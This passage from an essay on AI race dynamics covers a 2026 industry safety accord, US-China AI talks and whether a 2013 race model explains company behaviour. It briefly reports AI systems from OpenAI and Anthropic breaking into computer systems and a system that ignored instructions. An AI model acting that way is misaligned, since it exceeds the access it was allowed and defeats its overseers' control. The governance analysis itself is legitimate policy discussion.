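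The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that would keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

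The accord includes a modest version of the limits and verification that arms control requires. Companies will set standards and hire people to check compliance, but there are no legal penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection without penalties would not stop anyone from cheating. In a stag hunt, good inspection might be enough, but only if rivals could see the results, and none of the announced milestones provides for that. The accord may well prevent some accidents of the kind that happened in July, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI or change the reasons for racing.

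The United States and China have also begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

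Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details.

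The incident channel and the understanding about military decisions both address Gubrud's fear of a crisis in which each side rushes to strike first. A channel for explaining accidents could help a great deal in such a crisis, but it does little to reduce the temptation to neglect safety in order to finish first.

On that point the two governments remain far apart. At a regional summit on the same day, Trump told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports shortly before he met Xi. Tomasik quoted Greenwood's finding that arms-control agreements had never stopped a technological change the United States wanted, and nothing in these talks would do so either. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the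 G20 countries to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, which would require the support of both the United States and China, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports, citing Politico.

### Many contests and no final winner

Even a complete record of these years could not confirm the 2013 model, because it describes a different kind of competition. In the model, teams race once, and each team builds the first AI, loses to a team that does, or suffers a disaster. A company that lost the lead in 2025 could keep selling its product, study the rival system that had beaten it and try again a few weeks later. Han and colleagues found that when a race is long, income along the way matters much more than the final prize. A company earning such income has good reason to avoid an obvious accident, which would damage its reputation and drive customers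 away. It might act quite differently if it thought the next AI system would be the last one that mattered.

Nobody has yet measured the model's central quantity either, the probability that a company's AI would cause a disaster if that company won, so nobody can say whether it rises as rivals get closer. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were serious, but they can't be used to estimate the risk from AGI.

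AI developers' observable actions usually have more than one possible explanation. Anthropic may have dropped its promise to pause because of its rivals, as it said, or because the promise had become too hard to keep. OpenAI may have paused its training out of concern for the public or because it could not sell a system that ignored instructions. The 2013 model predicts the change in Anthropic's policy but not the pauses, though one changed policy and a few pauses are too few cases to test it.

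The companies' explanations are also not fully independent of the theory. Both OpenAI and Anthropic write that they want to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, and Anthropic describes its position as a collective action problem, a description Shulman and Armstrong also used in 2011. These are common expressions in economics, and neither company's policy credits the early papers. Still, people who had read about AGI races founded some of these companies, and they may describe their choices in those terms partly because they learned to think about AI that way.
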